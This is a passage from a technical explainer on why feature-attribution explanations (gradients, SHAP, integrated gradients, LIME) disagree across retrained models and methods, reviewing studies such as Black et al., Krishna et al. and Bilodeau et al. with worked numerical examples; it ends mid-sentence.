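Banks and hospitals retrain their models, often because new data have arrived. The new model may be as accurate as the old one and still give different attributions for the same person. Using larger samples to estimate the attributions doesn't remove this difference, because even the gradient, which a program computes exactly, changes when the model is retrained.

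### Two copies of one feature

Suppose two thermometers always agree, so that x₁ = x₂ in every record, and a model has to predict the temperature they show. At least three simple models do this perfectly:

| Model | Output at (1, 1) | Gradient | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| f = x₂ | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The gradients differ because the models differ, as with the earlier pair 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂. The last column shows that each model would give a different answer if the second thermometer broke and showed 0.

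The outcome of training can depend on the initial weights. Suppose a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ takes readings from two thermometers that always agree, and gradient descent adjusts its random initial weights in small steps to reduce the error. The error depends only on w₁ + w₂, so every step changes both weights by the same amount and keeps their difference constant. A run that starts at (0.8, 0.1) ends at (0.85, 0.15), and a run that starts at (0.1, 0.8) ends at (0.15, 0.85). The random seed, the number that sets the computer's random choices, therefore determines which thermometer gets the larger weight and is credited with more of the prediction.

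With a penalty on the squared weights, every run would end at (0.5, 0.5), because it has the smallest sum of squares. Deep networks have no guarantee that every run will reach the same weights, because their error usually has many minima that are about equally low.

Real features are rarely identical, but strong correlation has a similar effect. In ordinary linear regression with two standardised features, n records and noise variance σ², the difference between the estimated weights has variance

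2σ² / (n(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the features. At ρ = 0.98 this is 50 times as large as at ρ = 0. Regression has no seed, so here a new sample of records is what moves credit from one feature to the other.

### How much saliency maps changed

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, measured the effect on neural networks using five tabular datasets and two image datasets, mostly from finance and medicine. For each tabular dataset, they trained 500 networks that differed only in their random initial weights, and 500 that differed only in which single training example was left out. For each image dataset, they trained 200 of each kind.

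The study used the gradient as the attribution and compared the maps for the same test input across all 276 pairs of 24 randomly chosen networks. One measure was the share of the top five features that two networks had in common. As a baseline, the study also compared the maps that a single network gave for different inputs.

| Dataset | Different inputs, same network | Same input, new seed | Same input, one training example removed |
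|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Seizure (brain recordings) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Warfarin (drug doses) | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Adult (census income) | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Accuracy varied little among the networks trained with one example removed. Its standard deviation was at most 0.3 percentage points, except on German Credit, where it was 1.2 points.

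The seizure networks are the most worrying case. They were about 98% accurate, but two networks trained with different seeds shared on average only 0.6 of their top five features for the same recording. One network's maps for two different recordings overlapped at least as much. Each input is 178 successive readings from a brain recording. Neighbouring readings are probably similar, so a network could rely on one instead of another with little loss of accuracy.

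The German Credit figures are harder to interpret. For 57% of the test applicants, the 24 networks did not all predict the same label, so some comparisons are between explanations of different predictions. On the seizure data, this happened for only 6% of inputs. The study also used plain gradients throughout, which can change direction sharply between neighbouring inputs even within one network. Integrated gradients or Shapley values might have varied less.

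For photographs of clothing, the attribution maps differed more between two networks given the same photograph than between two photographs given to the same network. Maps for tissue samples agreed well across networks. Those networks all started from a version already trained on ImageNet, which probably reduced the effect of the random seed.

### The same labels with almost any gradient

Black's team also proved that a classifier's labels constrain its gradient very little. For any two-class classifier and almost any bounded, continuous function g, there is another classifier that gives each input the same label as the original does but has the gradient of g everywhere outside a narrow strip along the decision boundary.

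Suppose a classifier labels an input positive when x₁ > 0. A second function equals sin(x₂) + 1.1 where x₁ > 0 and sin(x₂) − 1.1 where x₁ < 0, with a steep ramp joining the two parts. It always has the same sign as x₁, so it produces the same labels. Adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, so away from the ramp the function's gradient is (0, cos x₂). A gradient explanation there therefore assigns x₁ no importance, although x₁ alone determines the label.

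The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, but not that training tends to produce them. It also applies only to the gradient. With integrated gradients, the path from a baseline of (−1, x₂) to the input (1, x₂) would cross the ramp, and the method would attribute the whole difference in output, 2.2, to x₁.

### Letting several networks vote

As a remedy, Black and colleagues proposed the selective ensemble. Several networks vote on the label, and the ensemble abstains unless the leading label beats the runner-up by a statistically significant margin. With two classes and a 5% significance level, at least nine out of ten networks must agree. An ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

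No two selective ensembles of ten or more networks gave conflicting labels for any test input. Ensembles of 20 networks with different seeds abstained on 1.4% to 3.6% of inputs, except on German Credit, where they abstained on 16.5%.

For explanations, the team averaged the networks' gradients for the majority label. This roughly doubled agreement on the main measures, and agreement kept rising as the team added networks. Abstaining helped further mainly where the networks often disagreed. The averaged gradient describes the ensemble that makes the decision, so it is fair to show a user, but the bank has to replace one network with 10 or 20.

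### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, argue that no ranking of correlated features can have three desirable properties at once. They write φⱼ(f) for the importance of feature j in a model f, typically its absolute SHAP value averaged over many records. Their rankings therefore describe whole models rather than single predictions. If j ≻ k means that feature j ranks above feature k, the properties are:

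- **Faithful:** a ranking is faithful to f if j ≻ k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model f.
- **Complete:** for every pair of features, either j ≻ k or k ≻ j, so there are no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients and Shapley values, which means that scores add up to a difference in output.

The theorem assumes what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. This property holds when, for any two features j and k in the same correlated group, j is more important than k in some model and less important in another.

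The four-line proof starts with a complete ranking, which must put one of the two features, say j, above the other, k. If the ranking is also stable, it must put j above k for every model. But k is more important in some model, and a ranking faithful to that model must put k above j. No ranking can do both, so none can be faithful, stable and complete.

Stated this way, the theorem is that one fixed ranking cannot match two models whose rankings differ. Caraker and colleagues concede in an appendix that this part is "trivially impossible" to avoid. The important question is whether equally good models actually rank features in opposite orders.

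The preprint uses symmetry to argue that retrained models can rank two features, j and k, in different orders. Suppose that swapping j and k changes nothing about the data, including their relation to the outcome, and that the training algorithm doesn't favour either one. Then a newly trained model is as likely to rank j first as k. If exact ties never happen, each order has a probability of one half. The preprint acknowledges that its argument for ruling out ties is informal.

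This argument depends little on correlation and would apply just as well to two independent features with equal effects. If the outcome is the sum of two such features, x₁ + x₂, any good model uses both about equally, and retraining might change their importance scores from (0.50, 0.51) to (0.51, 0.50). With two copies of one feature, retraining could change the scores from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Each change counts as one reversal in the ranking, but only the second would mislead someone who read the scores.

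### What the proofs cover and what the experiments measured

The researchers checked 305 statements with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real models.

The researchers' prediction for gradient boosting fits poorly. In this method, each new decision tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. If the first tree uses one of two similar features, it removes much of the signal they share and leaves less for the other. From idealised assumptions about how often each feature is used, the researchers derive that the first feature is 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the second, where ρ is the correlation between them. At ρ = 0.9 the predicted ratio is 5.3, but when they counted how often the trees split on each feature in simulated data, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending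 on tree depth. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, and the impossibility theorem doesn't depend on it.

Retraining a model can reverse the order of two features' importance. The researchers trained 50 boosted models on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which describe cell nuclei with 30 features. Two of these, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order reversed in 48% of comparisons. Their average importance was nearly equal, at 0.940 and 0.901. In data from Lending Club, a loan company, an applicant's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order remained stable.

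Some of the variation came from changes in the training data. In the main experiment, each seed also changed which records went into the training and test sets, and 162 of the 435 feature pairs were unstable, meaning that more than 10% of the models reversed their usual order. When the researchers kept the records fixed, 102 pairs were unstable. When they also turned off boosting's optional random subsampling, all 50 models gave identical rankings. With the seed held constant, training on different random selections of 80% of the records still made 45 pairs unstable.

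Neural networks varied more, with 380 unstable pairs across 20 networks. Because KernelSHAP adds sampling noise, the researchers also explained one network 20 times with different background records. Only 47 pairs were unstable with 50 background records, and 18 with 200. Most of the variation between networks therefore came from retraining.

#### The figure of 68%

According to the preprint's introduction, retraining changes the most important feature in 68% of 77 public datasets, but the survey behind this figure used a much weaker criterion. For each dataset, the researchers trained 20 boosted models with different seeds and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. They counted the dataset as unstable if at least one such pair, which could be the 40th and 41st most important features, had its usual order reversed in more than 10% of the models (at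 least three of the 20). Of the 77 datasets, 52 met this criterion.

A dataset with more features has more pairs that might meet this criterion. Among datasets with fewer than 20 features, 35% were unstable, compared with 93% of those with 20 or more.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because a test with 20 models will often miss a pair whose true reversal rate is just above 10%. But the survey could also overstate instability, because a pair with a true rate below 10% can cross that threshold by chance. Caraker and colleagues calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing it. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they varied independently, there would be a 79% chance that at least one crossed it.

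Two of their other experiments examined how the top feature varied between models. In a collection of newsgroup posts, the highest-scoring word was unstable across 50 models for 60% of documents. In simulated loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of the refused applicants would have received a different main reason from at least one of 25 models. The simulation shows how bad the problem can get, but the researchers chose the correlations themselves.

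### Averaging explanations over models

If no ranking can have all three properties, something has to give. Caraker and colleagues propose to accept ties. Their method, DASH, trains M models with different seeds and averages each feature's importance:

φ̄ⱼ = (φⱼ(f₁) + φⱼ(f₂) + … + φⱼ(f_M)) / M

This approach averages one method's explanations over many models, whereas Bhatt and colleagues average several methods' explanations for one model. If half the models give two features importances of (0.9, 0.1) and half give (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5). The variance of the average falls in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of models. On simulated data, averaging over 25 models reduced the share of reversals within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%.

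If two features are equally important, their averages over a finite number of models will still differ slightly, and a new set of models will reverse their order half the time, so the user needs a rule for declaring a tie. The researchers suggest treating the features as indistinguishable if the average gap between them is less than 1.96 times its standard error.

The breast cancer results also seem to overstate how much averaging over models helps. For worst perimeter and worst area, the reversal rate was 45% with one model, 30% with 25 and zero with 50. The researchers' formula predicts a rate of about 14% with 50 models and 5% with about 120. The rate likely fell to zero because the team had trained only 50 models, so every average over 50 used the same ones.

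A remedy that takes less computation is to report correlated features as a group, which Caraker and colleagues also recommend. In the thermometer example, the weights add up to 1 whatever the seed. Coarser summaries of images may be more stable for a similar reason. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares classifiers by how they rank regions of an image rather than single pixels, and reports that the correlations between these rankings stayed stable across training seeds for two network architectures.

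### Explaining one model or learning about the world

A strong reply to all of this is that each explanation can be correct for its own model. The attribution (1, 0) is correct for f = x₁ and (0, 1) is correct for f = x₂, just as the gradient was correct on both sides of a crease. Hwang and colleagues separate an explainer's sampling noise from differences after retraining, which may reflect real differences in how the models behave. Caraker and colleagues agree that SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model.

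One view is that variation in explanations across retrained models is useful, because it reveals that models with equal accuracy rely on different features and so might behave differently if those features were no longer correlated. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead treats the variation as a defect of explaining models after training. It proposes setting the list of concepts, the baseline and an additive structure in advance, so that every training run shares them. This makes the explanations easier to compare, but they may still disagree because the runs end with different parameters.

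Some ways of computing Shapley values hide most of the difference between the thermometer models. The models differ only on off-data inputs, where x₁ and x₂ are unequal. Filling in absent features with values that fit the others avoids such inputs, so it splits the credit equally between identical features, as in the earlier example. The split stays nearly equal when the features are only similar. If they are jointly normal with mean zero and a correlation of 0.98, the scores at the input (1, 1) are (0.51, 0.49) for f = x₁ and (0.49, 0.51) for f = x₂. The ranking still reverses, but each score changes by only 0.02.

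The reply is convincing for an applicant whom a bank has refused, because she wants to know how the deployed model reached its decision, and other models the bank could have trained are irrelevant to that. Caraker and colleagues suggest that if the main reason for a refusal alternates between income and the debt-to-income ratio across a lender's models, the lender should name both as joint reasons. That notice would be more consistent across models, but it would be false if the deployed model relied almost entirely on income. The researchers also call auditing a single model for reliance on a proxy for race a "coin flip", because audits of two retrained models might reach opposite conclusions. Both audits could be right, since one model may rely on the proxy and the other may not.

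The applicant does have reason to care about retraining if she plans to act on the explanation. She might spend a year paying off debts, only to be assessed by a new model that gives debts little weight.

A medical researcher, by contrast, might use the breast cancer model to learn which measurements indicate a tumour, with no interest in this particular trained model. If a new seed would have put area above perimeter, she can't learn anything about cancer from their order. Retraining the model many times is a sensible way for her to check this, and reporting the two measurements as tied is more honest than ranking them.

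The average attribution over many retrained models still describes only what models learn from the data. If x₁ causes the outcome and x₂ is a copy of x₁, the average may give each half the credit. Retraining on the same records cannot correct this. Someone has to change x₁ while leaving x₂ alone and see whether the outcome changes.

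## Different methods, different answers for the same prediction

Two methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction even when nobody has retrained the model and the samples are large enough to remove the noise. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

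### What counts as disagreement

All but one of the data scientists thought scores from different methods were not directly comparable. LIME, for example, returns the coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP divides up a predicted probability. They cared more about the top five to ten features. Most saw a disagreement if two methods produced different top features (21 people), gave the top features different signs (19) or put them in a different order (18). Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

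Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the k features with the largest scores, ignoring sign:

- **Feature agreement** is the share of the top k that both lists contain.
- **Rank agreement** is the share that both lists contain at the same position.
- **Sign agreement** is the share that both lists contain with the same sign.
- **Signed rank agreement** is the share that both lists contain at the same position and with the same sign.

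The other two measures work on any set of features the user picks. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

Suppose two methods explain one applicant's chance of getting a loan:

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.40 | −0.25 |
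| Debts | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Age | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Years employed | +0.05 | +0.05 |

Income and debts are the top two features in both columns, so for k = 2 the feature agreement is 1. Their order differs, so rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 0. Of these two features, only debts have the same sign in both columns, so sign agreement is 0.5. Over all four features, the rank correlation is 0.8, and the methods agree on the order of five pairs out of six. The applicant would probably care most about income, which helped her according to method A and hurt her according to method B, but this difference in sign doesn't affect the rank correlation or the pairwise agreement.

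Rank agreement can also exaggerate a difference. If one method lists features A, B, C, D and E, and another lists F, A, B, C and D, they share four of their top five features, but their rank agreement is 0 because adding F at the top moves each shared feature down one place.

### How often six methods disagreed

Krishna's team compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

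| Data | Features | Models | Predictions explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 7 | logistic regression, neural network, random forest, boosted trees | 1,482 |
| German Credit (loan applicants) | 20 | the same four | 200 |
| AG News (sentences from news articles) | words | LSTM, a recurrent neural network | 7,600 |
| PASCAL VOC (photographs) | pixels or image segments | ResNet-18 | 1,449 |

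For the tree models, they used only LIME and KernelSHAP. They raised the sample sizes until the explanations stopped changing much, and on COMPAS they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 combinations of features. Sampling noise therefore explains little of what they found.

For the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. On the news sentences, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On the photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of an image, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

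Some agreement is expected by chance. Two random orderings of n features have an expected feature agreement of k/n and an expected rank agreement of 1/n. On COMPAS, with k = 5 and n = 7, these are 0.71 and 0.14, so a feature agreement of 0.7 would be no better than chance. On the news data, 11 words are a quarter of an average sentence, so chance gives about 0.25 and 0.02. The gradient and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61 there, well above chance. The methods disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS, partly because German Credit has more features, which, as Krishna and colleagues suggest, leaves more possible orderings.

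### What people do when methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of COMPAS explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant on whom the two rankings agreed most. Even so, 68% of the responses said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

Participants who saw any disagreement said which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%. In 38% of cases they said it depended. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how new it was. Another third were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

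Choosing between explanations by intuition is a poor way to catch a model that is right for the wrong reasons. Someone who expects a risk score to depend on prior convictions will favour the explanation that ranks those convictions first, even if the model relied on race. One participant instead took high scores for age and race as a possible sign of biased data.

The paper reports that 86% of responses came from people who used arbitrary rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements. This percentage is unreliable because it is based on only the 14 participants who said they met disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules, such as preferring a well-documented package, and five had no way to decide. Only two tried to test which explanation was better, using a measure of faithfulness.

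An arbitrary choice of method can also be abused. Bove and colleagues warn that a company could run several methods and show the customer whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look reasonable.

### Correct answers to different questions

Krishna's team found that attribution methods disagreed about as much for neural networks as for logistic regression, or more. They suggested that complex models are harder to explain, so different methods may produce "differently false explanations". That may happen, but explanations can also differ without any of them being false.

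For the linear model 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ at the input (1, 10), the gradient is (2, 0.5), while gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both give (2, 5). The gradient ranks the first feature higher because it measures the effect per unit, while the other two methods rank the second higher because they measure each feature's total contribution. The rankings are the same in logistic regression, because the curve that turns the sum into a probability multiplies every slope by the same factor. This matches the pattern on COMPAS, where the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

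*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* extends this account to eight methods by treating each as fitting a linear function to the model over its own set of altered inputs, called a neighbourhood. Some fit the function to the model's outputs, and others fit it to the model's slopes.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | input plus vanishingly small noise | slopes |
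| SmoothGrad | input plus random noise | slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | input plus random noise | outputs |
| Integrated gradients | input multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| Gradient times input | input multiplied by a factor just below 1 | slopes |
| LIME | features switched off, favouring copies near the original | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | features switched off, with Shapley weights | outputs |
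| Occlusion | one feature switched at a time | outputs |

A model with one feature shows how the neighbourhood can change even the sign. Suppose the predicted benefit of a drug at dose x is

f(x) = 4x − x²

Suppose a model predicts the benefit of a drug as 4x − x², where x is the dose. The predicted benefit rises up to a dose of 2 and then falls. For a patient on a dose of 3, the prediction is 3. The gradient is 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, because a slightly higher dose would lower the predicted benefit. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value, both with a baseline of 0, give +3, because the predicted benefit is 3 higher than with no dose. Both results are correct, but a doctor who asked only whether the dose "contributed" would get opposite answers depending on the method.

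Under the paper's "no free lunch" theorem, if no linear function fits the model everywhere, any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood fits badly in another. For example, the line with slope −2 through the patient's point predicts a benefit of 2.8 at a dose of 3.1, where the true value is 2.79, but it predicts 9 at a dose of 0, where the true value is 0. This is a simple result, since a straight line cannot follow a curve, but in practice it means that nobody can identify the best method without specifying a neighbourhood.

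The paper proposes choosing among methods by testing whether the explanation recovers the model's weights when the model is linear. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass on continuous data. The others return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. This difference is partly a matter of convention, because dividing by the value would recover the weight, and a person who wants each feature's contribution needs the product. A more serious problem is that switching features on and off can miss how the output changes between those two states. For the function sin(x) at x = π, the output is 0 whether the feature is on or off, so KernelSHAP gives it a score of 0 although the slope there is −1.

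If disagreement between methods depends partly on the model, developers could train models to reduce it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes this approach, which would let developers control the amount of disagreement during training. Users would see fewer contradictions, but agreement between two methods would not show that either one answers their question.

### Several quantities called Shapley values

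SHAP alone can give different answers for the same prediction, depending on the convention for handling absent features. Its supporters often cite Shapley's theorem that only one way of dividing a total among players satisfies certain axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the theorem takes as given a value for every set of players. When the players are a model's features, those values depend on the convention, so the answer is unique only for a given convention.

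In one example, a model returns y² and ignores x. Almost all the records are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, so the average output is 2.5. A rare record, (5, 5), has an output of 25. If absent features take the values that usually accompany the known ones, x = 5 identifies the rare record as well as y = 5 does, so the two features split the 22.5 difference from the average equally, at 11.25 each. If absent features take fixed baseline values instead, x gets 0 because the model ignores it.

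When features are continuous, nearly every value can be unique. Any single feature then identifies the record, and all features get equal scores, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi tested this on 442 diabetes patients with a linear model that used only three of ten features. The version based on accompanying values gave the seven unused features non-zero scores, and adding a tiny amount of noise made all ten scores identical. Averaging over similar patients reduced the problem, but the scores then depended on how similar the patients had to be.

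Integrated gradients also generalise the Shapley value to features that change gradually instead of switching on and off. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give 180 and 36, while the ordinary Shapley values are 170 and 46, and both pairs add up to 216. Sundararajan and Najmi proved that each method is the only one to satisfy its own list of axioms, and the lists differ in one item. Integrated gradients satisfy proportionality, which requires the scores to be in proportion to the features' values, here 5 to 1, if the output depends only on the sum of the features. Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy demand monotonicity, which requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers its score. Choosing between the methods therefore requires choosing between these two axioms, and neither is obviously more important.

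Some explanations select a set of features instead of dividing a total among them. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) contrasts Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets, the smallest sets of features that are enough for the prediction, and considers both to be valid ground truths. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor or collateral, and an applicant has both. Relative to a baseline of having neither, the Shapley values give each feature half the credit. But each feature is sufficient alone, so there are two minimal subsets, and a method that reports only one omits the other.

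### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot tell a user

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attributions are not a safe guide to the effect of changing a feature, though many people read them that way. A positive score for income does not guarantee that more income would help, and a score of zero does not guarantee that income does not matter. The paper cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

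The drug example shows both errors. At a dose of 3, the score is +3, but raising the dose lowers the predicted benefit. At a dose of 4, the predicted benefit is 0, the same as with no drug, so the score is 0. Yet the slope there is −4, steeper than at a dose of 3.

The theorems cover every method that has both completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorems concern how the model's output behaves when one feature moves within a chosen distance of its current value, for example whether the output rises or falls.

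The proof relies on a mismatch between that question and the score. For a model with one feature, completeness fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′), so the score depends on the output at the baseline x′, which may be far from x. Suppose a second drug model matches the first for doses between 2.5 and 3.5 but predicts a benefit of 10 with no drug. Its score for a dose of 3 is −7, although the two models are identical near that dose. A third model could rise steadily from 0 to 3 and keep rising, and it would still score +3, like the original model. Bilodeau and colleagues use this mismatch to show that any local behaviour can occur with any score.

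Now let a user apply any rule for deciding from the score whether the output rises or falls. Let the specificity be the rule's worst chance of being right over all models that rise, and the sensitivity its worst chance over all models that fall. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule guarantees more than guessing does.

The result assumes that the baseline, or at least some of the background data, lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with linear pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do. The theorem does not hold for models known to be linear, and their scores do show the direction.

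#### Worst cases and trained networks

A guarantee over all models is a demanding standard, and training might never produce the models that defeat a rule. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered average performance over a simple family, f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. Take n = 2 and background data with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. The slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution score is 0.4a − 1, so they have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time.

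They state that the sign is wrong in 25% to 50% of cases whenever the background mean of xⁿ is between ½ and 1. This seems to need a further condition, such as a mean of zero, because a single baseline at 0.8 meets the stated condition, yet the signs then differ only about 2% of the time. It makes sense that a closer baseline does better, because the score then describes a smaller change.

The experiments with trained networks are stronger evidence. Bilodeau's team used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the network's output changed. They then tested whether attributions could predict the direction of the change, or predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost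 every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. The image tests varied single pixels, so they do not show whether a heatmap can identify an important region.

### Stating the question first

A good defense of SHAP and integrated gradients is that these tests check for something the methods do not compute. The score of +3 correctly measures how much better a dose of 3 is than no drug. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example of choosing the baseline to suit the question. If a refused loan applicant wants to know about things she can change, the user can set the baseline's age to hers, which gives age a score of 0.

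Other tools can answer questions about how nearby changes to the input affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient always identifies whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the changes are small enough. For larger changes, they recommend querying the model directly. The drug model predicts 3.19 at a dose of 2.9 and 2.79 at 3.1, so two queries are enough to show that the prediction is lower at the higher dose, without any attribution.

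If a feature affects the output over at least a tenth of the range of interest, 22 random queries of the model will detect this with 90% probability, since 0.9²² ≈ 0.10. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. In one example, Bilodeau's team needed about 20,000 queries to test whether a model was sensitive to a watermark of ten pixels. That many queries is feasible for most models, but not for a user without access to the model.

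*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a user who has only the explanation of one prediction learns nothing about the decision function unless the developer also asserts that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. An honest developer could assert this, but an outside auditor would have to trust the developer or test the claim. The paper also argues that such explanations, in their current form, probably could not be appropriate under the EU's AI Act.

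### Measures of faithfulness disagree too

Two of the survey participants scored every explanation for faithfulness and kept the best one, but *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* found that the winner depended on the test. Methods did best when the test altered features in the same way they do. The experiments used networks trained on life expectancy and home-loan data, and altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely affect the prediction. Replacing those features with zero put LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input ahead, while adding random noise to them favored the gradient and SmoothGrad.

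Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, test a selected set of features. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only those features remain, and a smaller drop is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when they are removed, and a larger drop is better.

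Suppose a classifier gives the phrase "not only good" a 0.9 probability of being positive. It gives 0.9 to "good", 0.5 to both "only" and "not only", and 0.1 to "not good". One explanation selects "good" and another selects "only".

| Selected word | Drop if only this word remains | Drop if this word is removed |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 0.4 |
| only | 0.4 | 0.8 |

"Good" is the better explanation by sufficiency, which measures whether a word can support the prediction on its own, while "only" is better by comprehensiveness, which measures whether the prediction requires the word.

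The third measure, infidelity, checks how well the scores predict changes in the output. The tester alters the input by an amount I, multiplies I by the scores φ, and compares the result with the actual change:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

For the drug at a dose of 3, the gradient is −2 and the average effect per unit of dose since the baseline is 3/3 = 1. If the tester lowers the dose by 0.1, the infidelity is 0.0001 for the gradient and 0.084 for the average effect. If the tester lowers it by 3, the infidelity is 81 for the gradient and 0 for the average effect. The ranking reverses even though the formula is the same, so even agreement on a measure would not settle which explanation is more faithful.

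Shanklin and colleagues examined eight measures of faithfulness, including Bhatt and colleagues' correlation between summed scores and changes in the output. They found that the measures differ in which altered inputs they use, which response from the model counts in an explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. They argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, because a list of scores can be accurate or inaccurate only once someone has specified what the scores are meant to show about the model.

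A US lender must send a refused applicant a notice stating the "principal reasons" for the decision. The official interpretation of the rules gives two example methods for choosing them. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant scored 20 points for credit history and 30 for income, while people near the pass mark average 30 and 32, and all applicants average 28 and 45. Her largest shortfall is credit history by the first method and income by the second, so the lender could send a notice giving either as the main reason.

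Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a third procedure, which computes Shapley values relative to an approved reference profile and reports the largest. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open. The notice is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders disclose the real basis of a decision, and a comparison with an approved applicant may serve that purpose. It is also meant to help applicants improve their chances, which requires knowing what would happen if they changed something.

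## Bhatt and colleagues: measuring explanations and combining them

A user with several conflicting explanations of one prediction could score them all and keep the best, or average them in the hope that their faults cancel out. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) defined three measures of explanation quality, compared six attribution methods on two of them, and then looked for ways to combine explanations to improve one measure at a time.

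### Sensitivity, faithfulness and complexity

Explanation sensitivity is how far attributions differ between neighbouring inputs with the same prediction. Let φ(x) be the list of scores for an input x, and let D measure the distance between two such lists. The neighbours of x are the records z in the dataset that lie within a radius r of x and get the same prediction. Then

maximum sensitivity = max D(φ(x), φ(z)), over all neighbours z

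average sensitivity = Σ P(z) × D(φ(x), φ(z)), over all neighbours z

where P(z) is the weight given to each neighbour. An explanation has a low maximum if no similar record has a very different explanation, while a low average allows a few exceptions.

Unlike the local Lipschitz estimate, neither formula divides by the distance between the inputs. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, had proposed a similar maximum over all nearby points, including artificial ones. They preferred it because the Lipschitz ratio can be infinite for a ReLU network. For max(x₁, x₂), the gradients on either side of the line x₁ = x₂ are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. As two inputs on opposite sides of the line move closer together, the ratio grows without limit, but the maximum sensitivity stays at 1.41.

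To measure faithfulness, Bhatt's team picks many sets S of k features, resets each set to its baseline values, and checks whether the scores predict the resulting drop in output:

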